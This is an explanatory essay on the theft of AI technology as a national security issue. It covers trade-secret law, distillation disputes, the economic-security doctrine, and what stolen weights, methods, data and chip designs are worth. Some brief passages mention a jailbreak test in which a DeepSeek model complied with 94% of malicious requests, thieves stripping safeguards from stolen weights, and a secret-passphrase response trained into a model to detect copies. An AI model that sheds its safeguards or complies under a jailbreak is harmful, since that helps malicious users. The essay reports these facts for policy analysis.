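# Theft of AI technology as a national security problem, and why states may steal AI rather than invent it

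## What AI companies keep secret, and the ways it can be taken

Theft of AI technology means unlawfully taking the information a company uses to build or run its AI models. It is a recent form of industrial espionage, and governments, especially the US government, increasingly treat it as a threat to national security as well as a loss to the company. The main targets are the few companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. These companies sell access to their models to almost anyone but disclose little about how they made them.

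A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that together turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. The weights start out random. During pretraining, specialised chips in a data centre process trillions of words, and after each batch a program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions slightly. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples and human ratings of its answers until it follows instructions reliably. They then stop changing the weights. When a customer sends a question, the developer's chips use the weights to generate an answer, a fragment of text at a time. The customer receives only this text and has no access to the weights.

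### Four kinds of secret

In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) divided a frontier developer's secrets into four kinds: the finished model, and the algorithms, data and hardware used to make it. Toner leads a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

The finished model is stored as a file of weights. Toner put the size of this file at several terabytes for the leading models of April 2026. That much data is hard to send out over a company network unnoticed, but it fits on one or two ordinary hard drives, which are easy to carry. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model and modify it freely, so most people in the field make protecting the weights the top priority.

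Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to design and train a model: its architecture, the order of the training steps, the small practical tricks, the research ideas nobody has tried in public yet. Toner observed that such a secret often amounts to a few sentences, perhaps only one. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the think tank RAND, give a wider range. At one end is a tuning trick that a researcher could mention in conversation; at the other is a custom training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code. A bulky secret is harder to steal, but the study found no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how hard it is to carry off. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, is compact enough that an idea of its kind could slip out in an overheard phone call or a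 chat at a party. (Google's researchers chose to publish that one.)

Training data includes huge amounts of text from the public internet, which rivals can also collect. The parts worth hiding are those made specifically for training: expert-written sample answers, rankings of one answer against another, and text generated by other AI models. Outside suppliers produce some of this data, so it can also leak from them.

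Finally, companies that design their own AI processors, such as Google, keep those designs secret. A stolen design is of little use without access to an advanced chip factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs the great majority of those. Nor does a design provide compute, the computing power that a developer uses to train or run models. Compute can't be copied like a file because it comes from physical chips, which a country has to make, buy, rent or smuggle.

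### Trade secrets, patents and copyrights

Most of the legal protection these things have comes from trade secret law. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify as a trade secret if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and if it has economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. No government office grants or registers a trade secret. It lasts as long as these conditions hold, which may be forever, but the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Intellectual Property Toolkit* warns that an owner who loses one cannot get it back.

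Unlike a trade secret, a patent requires the inventor to publish enough detail for others to make and use the invention. In return, the inventor gets the right to stop them from doing so for up to 20 years. That right can apply even to someone who develops the same idea independently, whereas trade secret law doesn't protect against independent discovery. Copyright protects original creative works such as books, songs and photographs. It can cover a developer's program code, but not the idea the code carries out.

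AI companies usually have good reason to keep a training method secret rather than patent it. A patent would disclose the method to every competitor, and a US patent has no force in China. The drawback of secrecy is that the law does not protect the owner against a rival who develops the same method independently.

### Lawful imitation, breach of contract and theft

Much copying is therefore legal. Anyone may use the method in a published paper, subject to any patent. They may also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and study or adapt it as its licence allows. The federal definition of "improper means" expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation, so a company may take apart a product it obtained lawfully, or discover the same secret through its own research.

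According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some innovations give their owner an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years. Some training tricks can stay secret because they leave no trace that an outsider could detect, while others become apparent once the product is on sale. The RAND study gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The concept was easy to notice and then to reproduce.

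Hiring another company's researchers is also lawful, within limits that are hard to enforce. Researchers who change jobs may bring their general skill and experience, but not their old employer's secrets. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, facts can be trade secrets even if the employee has only memorised them. When a secret is one sentence long, it is hard to distinguish from general experience. Toner noted that algorithmic secrets frequently pass between companies, and between countries, when researchers change jobs.

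Someone steals a trade secret when they take it by improper means, which include bribery, hacking and inducing an employee to break a duty of confidence. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes, as the USPTO's *Trade secrets* page explains. Economic espionage is stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, its agents, or a body it substantially controls. The other crime, theft of trade secrets, requires only that someone other than the owner gains and that the thief intends or knows the owner will be harmed. A researcher who steals for a private Chinese company may therefore be guilty of only the second crime, unless prosecutors can tie the company or the theft to the Chinese state.

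Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, is harder to classify. Developers routinely distill their own models, and the dispute is over outsiders doing it. According to CSIS's *Protecting Our Edge*, OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to use its models' outputs to build competing models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all treated such use by Chinese developers as a breach of their terms. A breach of contract is a civil matter between a company and its customer. The company can close the account and can sue if it can find a defendant within a court's jurisdiction.

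Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that distillation is mostly not theft under current US law. Copyright does not help the developer, because distillation copies none of its code and the model's answers have no human author. Patent law does not help either, because training on answers does not by itself use a patented method. That leaves trade secret law, where the objection is that ordinary answers are not secret, because anyone with an account can get them. Sokhansanj concedes that the case would change if the copiers had obtained something the developer withholds from customers, such as a model's full hidden reasoning, but sees no evidence that they have.

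There is a respectable argument that copying a model through mass querying can be trade-secret theft. The statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means, and US companies accuse the copiers of opening accounts under false identities. A claim also requires a secret. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes a theory that the secret is everything the model has learned, which its owner made available only through controlled access. On that view, mass querying seems closer to extracting something the owner decided not to release than to taking apart a product one has bought. A federal appeals court once allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass collection of insurance quotes from a public website, although Sokhansanj points out that the case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code.

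The federal law against computer intrusion may reach further. Breaking a website's terms does not normally violate it, since the Supreme Court held in 2021 that a violation depends on whether users got into a part of the system that was closed to them. A developer has a better case if it cut off a customer who then returned under a false name. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April that it was uncertain whether the computer-intrusion, digital-copyright or economic-espionage statutes prohibit the practice.

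Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses Washington of a double standard because the Justice Department defends American companies' training on copyrighted text as fair use, while the government calls Chinese training on American models' answers a malicious attack. "Unauthorised distillation" means distillation against the provider's terms, whether or not it is legal.

A foreign developer or government can take a company's AI technology in three main ways. An insider, such as an employee or contractor with legitimate access, can copy files or pass on what they know. An outsider can break into the company's network and take whatever is stored or discussed there. A customer, or thousands of accounts posing as customers, can query the model on a huge scale and use the answers to train another model.

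### Leaders and followers

Here, the leader is the company or country whose models first reach a given level of capability. A fast follower reaches the same level soon afterwards, partly by learning from the leader, whether lawfully or not. The lead is the number of months between the leader reaching that level and the follower reaching it. If an American model can do a certain job in January and a Chinese model can do it in July, the lead is six months, however much American models have improved by then.

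In late 2026 the United States leads China in AI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier against dozens of Chinese developers. The Chinese companies that recur in American accusations include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba. In April, Lohn estimated that Chinese models were about half a year behind, and in November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap could reach nine months. Chinese companies are ahead in open-weight models, however.

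US export controls and Chinese policy both limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. The US relaxed its rules somewhat in late 2025, but the US commerce secretary told the Senate in April 2026 that China had bought none of the newly permitted chips. According to Lohn, Chinese policy favours domestic suppliers even when this causes shortages. Meanwhile, smugglers have brought billions of dollars' worth of chips into China.

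How the followers stay so close with less compute is disputed. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) credits greater efficiency. It also reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, while analysts doubted that this was the only explanation. Toner finds strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation, but thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She warns against making policy as if Chinese progress rested only on theft.

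Others, including Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman sponsoring a bill against distillation, see a deliberate strategy. He told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that China and other rivals choose to stay six to twelve months behind, let American companies pay for the research, and copy the results for 5 to 10% of the cost, until the American market falters and they can overtake it. The percentages are his own. Lohn describes Chinese motives as more mixed. In his account, the Chinese government blocks American AI services at home, fears depending on foreign technology that a rival could cut off, and seems to care more about spreading cheap, adequate models around the world than about having the best one.

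Still, Harrigan's version raises the question of when a state does better by taking AI than by inventing it, and that question does not depend on his figures. A country six months behind has less reason to steal, because it will soon have much of what it might take. But it also has the engineers and chips to use a stolen model or method at once, which a country five years behind does not. It is therefore unclear whether a shorter lead makes theft more or less attractive.

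## Why theft from companies is treated as a threat to the state

When a foreign rival copies an American company's model or method, the company bears the direct loss. Governments claim that the theft also makes the country less secure. Officials usually shorten this claim to the slogan "economic security is national security", which leaves out how harm to the company harms the state.

### The doctrine since 1996

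In the United States, this view took shape after the Cold War. In 1992 the director of the CIA, Robert Gates, told a House committee that many foreign intelligence services were changing their targets in a world that increasingly measured national power in economic as well as military terms. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Industrial Espionage Act of 1996* (1996), a report on one of the bills behind the Economic Espionage Act, quotes Gates and agrees. The committee wrote that economic strength now mattered as much as arms, and that the theft of a piece of information could hurt a business more than arson at its factory. The House Judiciary Committee's *Economic Espionage Act of 1996* (1996) reasons that because "the nation's economic interests are a part of its national security interests", a threat to those economic interests is also a threat to national security.

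This reasoning is too broad. An efficient foreign steel mill also threatens American economic interests, but the committee was not asking the FBI to investigate steel mills. The committee limited its claim to theft, though nothing in the reasoning requires that limit.

In 1996, China was one of many concerns. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, testified that the bureau's economic espionage cases had doubled in a year, from 400 to 800, and involved 23 countries. Some were old adversaries, and others were long-standing allies that used their easy access to American companies to collect secrets. When Senator Herb Kohl introduced the Senate bill, he blamed "our trading partners" (U.S. Senate, *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, 1996). Clinton (1996) promised in *Statement on Signing the Economic Espionage Act of 1996* that the law would both protect business revenue and advance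 national security.

The slogan appears in the first Trump administration's National Security Strategy of 2017. Lewik's *Promote and Protect the U.S. National Security Innovation Base* reproduces a passage in which the administration accused competitors such as China of stealing intellectual property worth hundreds of billions of dollars every year. The administration used the term "innovation base" for the universities, laboratories and companies that turn ideas into products, and so counted private companies among the things the state had to defend. In July 2020 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, called Chinese economic espionage a threat to economic security and, by extension, to national security.

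*Economic Security with American Characteristics*, a comparison by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, finds that the 2017 US National Security Strategy used the term "economic security" only twice and that the Biden administration's 2022 strategy did not use it at all. The second Trump administration's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) gives the subject two pages, calls it "fundamental to national security" and promises to end "grand-scale intellectual property theft and industrial espionage". The same section covers trade deficits, the return of factories from abroad, energy exports and the strength of American banks.

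Japan and the European Union drew up narrower versions. Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 covers supplies of critical goods, the safety of essential infrastructure, and state support for important technologies, and it lets the government keep sensitive patent applications secret. The European Economic Security Strategy of June 2023 lists the leakage of technology as one of four risks, alongside risks to supply chains, risks to critical infrastructure, and the risk that foreign governments will exploit economic dependence to apply pressure. In both, fear of dependence is at least as prominent as fear of theft.

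In April 2026 American officials applied the doctrine directly to AI models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill describing the unauthorised extraction of model capabilities by certain foreign entities as a threat to national security and foreign policy. A day later the White House science office issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, most of them based in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, recounts both events.

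Theft from a company can harm the state in four ways. A rival state's military and spies may use the stolen technology, and the country's lead over that rival may shrink. Domestic companies may earn less and so have less to spend on research, and the country may end up relying on foreign suppliers. Most of this damage falls on people other than the company's owners, which is the economic case for government involvement. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, argues that AI developers underinvest in security for this reason.

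### Use by the rival's military and spies

The best-documented case is the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek's models. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found dozens of procurement contracts in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) sought systems built on these models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined nearly 3,000 of the PLA's AI-related contracts and concluded that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which directs civilian technology towards the armed forces, gives commercial laboratories' work a regular route into military systems. American officials have also said DeepSeek willingly supports Chinese military and intelligence operations.

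CNAS reports that Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a system powered by DeepSeek. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American developer Anthropic, lists coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and supporting offensive hacking as other military uses. Contracts are good evidence of what an army wants and buys, but they provide little evidence of how well the systems work.

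All this shows that the PLA uses Chinese models. The argument from theft also requires that something taken from American companies made those models more useful to the PLA than they would otherwise have been, which is much harder to show. CNAS considers the existing evidence sufficient for action, but concedes that measuring the effect directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and that outside analysts have none of what they would need to do this.

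The PLA does not need stolen models either. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at a PLA academy, had built a chatbot for military use on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. Theft therefore helps the PLA only to the extent that the stolen capability exceeds that of the best model it could get lawfully. Mahmood goes much further and asserts, without identifying the technology or the theft, that in April 2026 Iran attacked American forces with weapons powered by Chinese AI "made with stolen U.S. technology".

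This part of the argument mostly fails if the thief is an ally, since better AI in an ally's armed forces is usually welcome. The remaining danger is that the ally guards its copy badly and the rival steals it.

If a Chinese company copies an American capability and publishes the result as open weights, the PLA doesn't have exclusive use of it, because American forces can download it too. But so can criminal groups and small states that could never have stolen it themselves. Just Security warns that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safety limits. In a US government test that Anthropic cites, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The test shows that the DeepSeek model's safeguards were weak, but not that distillation was the cause, since DeepSeek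 may have put less work into them.

### A smaller lead

In 1996 the Senate Judiciary Committee asked whether a person who downloads a company's source code has stolen anything, given that the company still has the original. The company has lost exclusive possession of the code. A state can suffer the same kind of loss. If China copies a model that an American agency uses, the agency can still use it just as well but can no longer count on China not having it.

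How much this matters depends on what the state does with its head start. Anthropic gives the example of its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed those bugs. The example comes from the company selling the model, but the reasoning is sound. A lead of a few months is valuable when defenders can use it to fix vulnerabilities, and less valuable if the leader leaves the model idle. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster across its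 economy and security services.

Theft also weakens export controls on chips, the main American policy for staying ahead in AI. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74% and China's at 14%. The controls are meant to preserve that gap. A Chinese developer that distils American models gets part of the benefit of American chips without owning them and, as CNAS points out, frees its own chips for other work. Other Chinese developers can then learn from its model.

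An ally's theft does little harm in this respect. In its 2025 strategy, the White House adds allies' $35 trillion of annual output to America's $30 trillion when it describes the economic weight it hopes to bring against China, and a technically stronger ally increases that weight as long as it remains an ally. Publishing a stolen capability as open weights keeps China from gaining a lead over other countries, since they can all catch up to the same level, but it does not restore America's lead over China.

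### Less money for research

A frontier developer spends billions of dollars on training and tries to earn the money back through subscriptions and paid access. A competitor that obtains the same capability without most of the cost can charge less, or nothing. According to Just Security, Chinese companies that distil American models and publish the results are subsidising the world's AI users at the American developers' expense. The harm to the state comes later, if the developer can't afford the research that would have produced the next advance.

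Theft can ruin a company. The Senate Judiciary Committee heard from the former head of Ellery Systems, a Colorado firm that supplied software to government projects, mainly in NASA astrophysics. An employee sent the company's source code to another person, possibly at the request of a foreign government, and the firm never recovered.

Nothing similar has happened to a frontier AI company. Anthropic has asked for protection, but it also says that American developers have "a colossal capital advantage" from their revenues and financing, and that businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed ones. So far the argument rests more on how the business works than on measured losses in sales. It may still prove right if the copies keep improving.

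The argument that theft weakens the state by reducing companies' income also counts against some protective measures. In his testimony for CSIS, Benjamin Jensen argued that export restrictions cut American companies off from fast-growing markets, leaving them less revenue to reinvest in frontier research.

A French or Israeli copy takes sales from an American company just as a Chinese one does, so it makes no difference here whether the thief is an ally. This helps explain why the lawmakers of 1996, who were very worried about competitiveness, also complained about allies. The House Judiciary Committee counted theft by one American company from another as industrial espionage too, but the security argument barely applies to it because the income and skills stay in the country. Publishing a model's weights openly makes the loss of income worse, since few customers will pay much for what they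 can download free, but it also benefits the American businesses that download the model.

### Reliance on foreign suppliers

In its 2025 strategy, the White House cites Alexander Hamilton for the principle that the United States must never depend on an outside power for components essential to its defence or economy. Theft could create such dependence if cheap copies drove the original makers out of business, leaving the copier as the only supplier.

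Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, show why governments fear this. Just Security argues for sanctions on Chinese AI companies but warns that China's most effective reply would be to restrict exports of critical minerals, because the United States has hardly any domestic capacity to separate the heavier rare earths. A supplier can use that dependence to punish a government for acting against it.

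For AI this is still a forecast, since the United States doesn't depend on any Chinese model, but Chinese models are on sale there. CNAS notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer access to open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot through their cloud services. Those models run on the cloud companies' own computers, and their developers can't recall files others have already downloaded, so open weights create a weaker dependence than rare earths do. However, the developers could stop publishing new versions, and Anthropic says that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

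Anthropic is more concerned about other countries depending on Chinese AI than about the United States doing so. In its pessimistic scenario for 2028, much of the developing world runs cheap, adequate Chinese models in data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba, and China gains influence over those markets. The United States would lose influence without necessarily becoming dependent on China itself.

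The 2025 strategy is unclear about whether relying on an ally is a problem. One passage rejects dependence on "any outside power", while the next rejects only reliance on "any adversary, present or potential". The United States already relies on Taiwan for its most advanced chips. Most European countries and Japan rely on foreign, mainly American, companies for the leading AI models, so a European official worried about dependence may have the United States in mind as well as China.

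### Putting a figure on the losses

Officials who argue that theft endangers the state often cite a dollar figure for the losses. In 1996 both committees cited a survey of companies by a security industry association, which put potential losses at $63 billion a year. The figure that has dominated the debate since then comes from the IP Commission (2017), a private bipartisan group led by a former director of national intelligence and a former ambassador to China. It added three items to estimate that theft of intellectual property cost the American economy between $225 billion and $600 billion a year.

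| Item | Low | High | How the commission got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | $29 billion | $41 billion | Assumed that 20% of the fakes, by value, replaced a genuine sale |
| Pirated software | $18 billion | $18 billion | 0.1% of US output |
| Stolen trade secrets | $180 billion | $540 billion | 1% to 3% of US output |

Trade secrets make up about four-fifths of the low total and nine-tenths of the high one, so both totals depend mostly on the range of 1% to 3%. That range comes from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PwC and CREATe.org, a group that advises companies on protecting intellectual property. Passman (2014), the group's head, told the Senate that the researchers had assumed trade secret theft was similar in scale to other illicit activities, such as fraud, corruption, copyright theft and black markets, instead of counting thefts.

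*Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, calls the inputs "guesstimates" and quotes the economist Stephen Roach, who thought it took "a rather large leap of faith" to get from them to a share of national output. The paper gives two figures that are much smaller than the commission's. The first, based on legal settlements, is about $100 million a year. The second is about $2.1 billion, or around 1% of the commission's low figure for trade secrets. It assumes that trade secrets leak abroad at the rate at which shops lose stock, 1.62%, and applies that rate to the roughly $129 billion that foreigners paid in 2019 to use American intellectual property.

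These alternatives also have faults. Settlements cover only thefts that a company discovered and took to court, against a defendant the court could reach, and a foreign intelligence service doesn't pay damages. The leakage figure borrows its rate from shoplifting, which is no better a guide to espionage than tax evasion is. Passman conceded in GE's *Companies Mobilizing Against Trade Secret Theft* that national losses are hard to measure, but defended the proxy method as reasonable. The commission pointed out that many victims never learn of a theft or keep quiet about it, and that its total left out most patent infringement for lack of data. The true figure could lie almost anywhere between the two camps' estimates.

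Politicians have also used the total carelessly. The commission's figure covers theft by people of every nationality, including Americans. But the US Trade Representative's office presented it in 2018 as the cost of Chinese theft alone, according to the Niskanen Center's *Bad Math on Chinese IP Theft Is Used to Justify Trade War*.

Even an accurate total would be a poor measure of the threat to the state. It would include fake handbags as well as jet engine designs, and it would value a stolen secret by the sales its owner lost. If the PLA stole a targeting method and never sold it, the owner might lose no sales.

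### Objections to the doctrine

In a 1994 essay, *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession*, the economist Paul Krugman criticized treating countries as rival firms. Coca-Cola and Pepsi are almost pure rivals, he argued, because Pepsi's workers buy a negligible share of Coca-Cola's output, whereas countries are each other's customers and suppliers. Countries also don't go out of business, and their living standards depend mostly on their own productivity. On this view, a Chinese company that copies an American model has wronged the model's owner, but Americans as a whole may be better off if they get cheaper AI.

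Krugman made an exception for status and power. He wrote that a country that grows faster than others rises in political rank, even if its growth makes nobody else poorer. Worries about the PLA's weapons or a shrinking American lead are about power, so his argument doesn't refute them. It is a stronger objection to the claim about lost income, and strongest against the idea that a trade deficit is a security problem.

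That idea is now official policy, which supports the charge that "security" has become a cover for protectionism. Foley & Lardner's *When Trade Becomes National Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, reads the 2025 strategy as making tariffs a standing tool of national security. American companies make the charge too. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, complained that the Biden administration had cloaked its global limits on chip sales in the language of national security, as Jensen reported in the CSIS testimony. The White House itself had written that "to focus on everything is to focus on nothing," criticising earlier administrations for defining the national interest so broadly that it covered almost everything.

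Defenders can correctly reply that a threat may be real even if someone has used it as a pretext, but they must still explain which loss each measure would prevent. The answer is obvious for blocking chip purchases by a developer that supplies the PLA, but not for a tariff on an ally's cars, at least where stolen technology is concerned. The EU's strategy addresses this problem by calling for measures that are proportionate to the risk and precise about which goods and sectors they cover.

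The AI companies have money at stake as well. Anthropic asks Washington to tighten chip controls, make unauthorised distillation clearly illegal and promote American AI abroad. If its argument is right, each measure would help national security, but each would also hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors or help it find customers. Much of the evidence about distillation comes from the companies' own records, which outsiders cannot inspect. Still, a commercial motive doesn't show who is right about chip controls, because companies on both sides have one. Nvidia, which sells chips, says that restricting them weakens America, while Anthropic, which sells access to models, says the opposite.

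The Chinese government denies that it supports commercial theft, and regularly accuses Washington of "overstretching" the concept of national security to hold Chinese companies back. China's own concept is about as broad, since its 2015 National Security Law names economic security as the foundation of national security, which is close to the American slogan.

The doctrine that economic security is national security also creates a difficulty for the United States. American governments have long held that spying to protect the state is normal but stealing secrets to help companies is not. The bills of 1996 exempted lawful activity by American agencies. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. Under the doctrine, however, a Chinese official can argue that stealing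 a trade secret is ordinary spying for the state. The United States replies that the distinction depends on who receives the secret and for what purpose, but this test is hard to apply to an AI model that a company sells and an army also uses.

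## What a stolen AI system is worth to the thief

A stolen AI system is worth what it lets the thief do that would otherwise have taken longer, cost more, or been impossible. The owner's spending is a poor guide to that value, though the case for guarding frontier AI often starts there. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and argues that an adversary who steals the weights bypasses the underlying research entirely and could erase years of technological advantage.

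### The cost of building a frontier model

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the cost of the most expensive single training run up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the costs and growth of AI. They count the cost of the chips only for the share of their working life that the run used, so a company that owned no chips would have to pay far more upfront.

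Developers do a lot of experimentation before the final training run of an AI model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, generating training text, basic research and unreleased models. The final runs' share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers, although the margins of error are wide.

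These sums have since grown. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute for 2025 cost $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for answering customers, based on press reports of the company's projections. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If research took the same share as in 2025, it cost about $6 billion that quarter, more than OpenAI's research compute for all of 2024. The total was higher because chips were scarce. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that half of the quarter's compute and infrastructure spending went on chips rented at short notice, which cost much more than chips under long contracts.

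A thief saves only as much of this as it would have spent to catch up by other means. Most of the money goes to exploration, and Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what worked could replicate the result for a fraction of the original cost. Competitors lawfully learn much of what worked from published papers and from the products themselves.

That saving also shrinks with time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that better algorithms and cheaper chips cut the cost of training a model of a given standard about fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that cost $400 million to train would cost $100 million to match a year later, and $25 million the year after.

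### What each kind of secret is good for

| Secret | What the thief can do at once | What else it needs | How quickly the value fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model, adapt it, remove its safeguards | Chips and engineers to run it | Within months for most uses |
| Algorithmic secrets | Very little | Skilled researchers, compute, data and a new training run | Weeks to years, depending on when others find the same thing |
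| Training data | Improve a model it already has | Some compute and a decent model to start from | Quickly for AI-written text, probably more slowly for expert work |
| Chip designs | Almost nothing | An advanced factory, special memory and packaging | Often before the thief can produce the chip |

A thief with the weights and enough chips can have a frontier model running within days. The owner can't see the thief's requests, refuse them or cut off access. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that malicious actors could remove a stolen model's safeguards and would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain its developer.

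The weights are far less useful as a guide to building the next model. Banerjee observes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that they reveal the model's architecture but little else. The file does not show how the developer selected its training text, how it ordered the training steps, or which experiments failed. A thief can train the stolen model further or use it to write training text for another, but building a larger model from scratch requires a method that the weights do not supply. Banerjee allows for an exception if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, since the thief could then extract secrets by asking the model for them.

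Stolen weights are also hard to profit from. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips. Offering the model to the public could also expose the theft. The owner can train a model to respond distinctively to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any service it suspects. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a private copy, but Banerjee doubts that the weights are worth that much.

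Algorithmic secrets, by contrast, take longer to use but stay useful for longer. Before a better training method is any help, the thief's engineers have to understand it and fit it into their own system. That takes what economists call absorptive capacity, meaning the skill, staff and equipment needed to use other people's knowledge. Then they have to train a new model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes that this takes three months, during which the leaders move further ahead. But the method will also improve the thief's next model, and perhaps several after that, and it spares the thief some of the experiments that took up most of the owner's research compute.

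Stolen methods can close only part of the gap between thief and owner. Suppose the owner has ten times the thief's compute and its methods get three times as much out of each chip, for an overall advantage of thirty to one. If the thief steals every method, the advantage falls to ten to one but no further, because the owner still has the methods too. Some methods also favour the side with more chips. The transformer, for example, brings larger savings in compute as training runs grow.

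An algorithmic secret loses its value once others work it out, which can happen fast. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Records of failed experiments probably keep their value longer, since developers seldom publish them and they can't be inferred from the finished product.

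A thief who takes both the weights and the methods can use the model now and knows how to build its successor. Banerjee thinks this combination is likely, because an intruder who can reach the weights has probably already taken many of the algorithmic secrets.

Training data is quicker to use than a method, because the thief can add it to an existing model in post-training, without repeating the pretraining. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, whereas pretraining takes trillions. But models usually develop broad reasoning ability through trial and error on practice tasks, so the thief would have to build or steal those tasks as well. Answers written by an older AI model lose their value as soon as a better model can write new ones, but an expert's solution to a problem that models still get wrong should stay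 useful until they get it right.

A chip design is the hardest to use. The thief needs access to an advanced factory, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join the memory to the processor. Epoch AI found that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's supply of that memory and packaging, by value, in 2025. US export controls have effectively closed the Chinese market for the memory, according to Epoch AI, and the three main suppliers have almost none left to sell. A stolen design might still teach Chinese engineers something they could use in their own chips.

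### How chips limit the use of stolen weights

A thief can copy the weights as often as it likes, but each running copy occupies chips. For example, if one copy needs 16 chips, a thief with 10,000 chips to spare can run 625 copies at once.

The owner can run far more copies of the model than the thief can. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to 1.74 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. About half of its compute that year went to running models for users. If the thief's chips are also H100s, that half would run about 54,000 copies of the same model, or 87 for each copy the thief runs. Each copy can serve many users at once, whether the owner or the thief runs it.

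Running the copies is expensive too. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, which comes to between $130 million and $260 million a year for 10,000 chips. Within a few years the thief could spend as much on running the model as it saved by not training it.

Reasoning models further limit how much work a thief's chips can do because they use more computation for each answer. Ord calculates that if each task takes a hundred times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The thief's 625 copies would then do the work of about six. Ord also argued that weights would become less worth stealing if training runs stopped growing. Training runs have kept growing, so that part of the argument has not held up so far, but the thief still has to pay the running costs.

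China has far more than 10,000 chips, although most of them are already in use. With 100,000 it could run 6,250 copies. It would need far more to match OpenAI, whose computers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. At that price the thief would need about $72 billion, as well as someone willing and able to sell it the chips.

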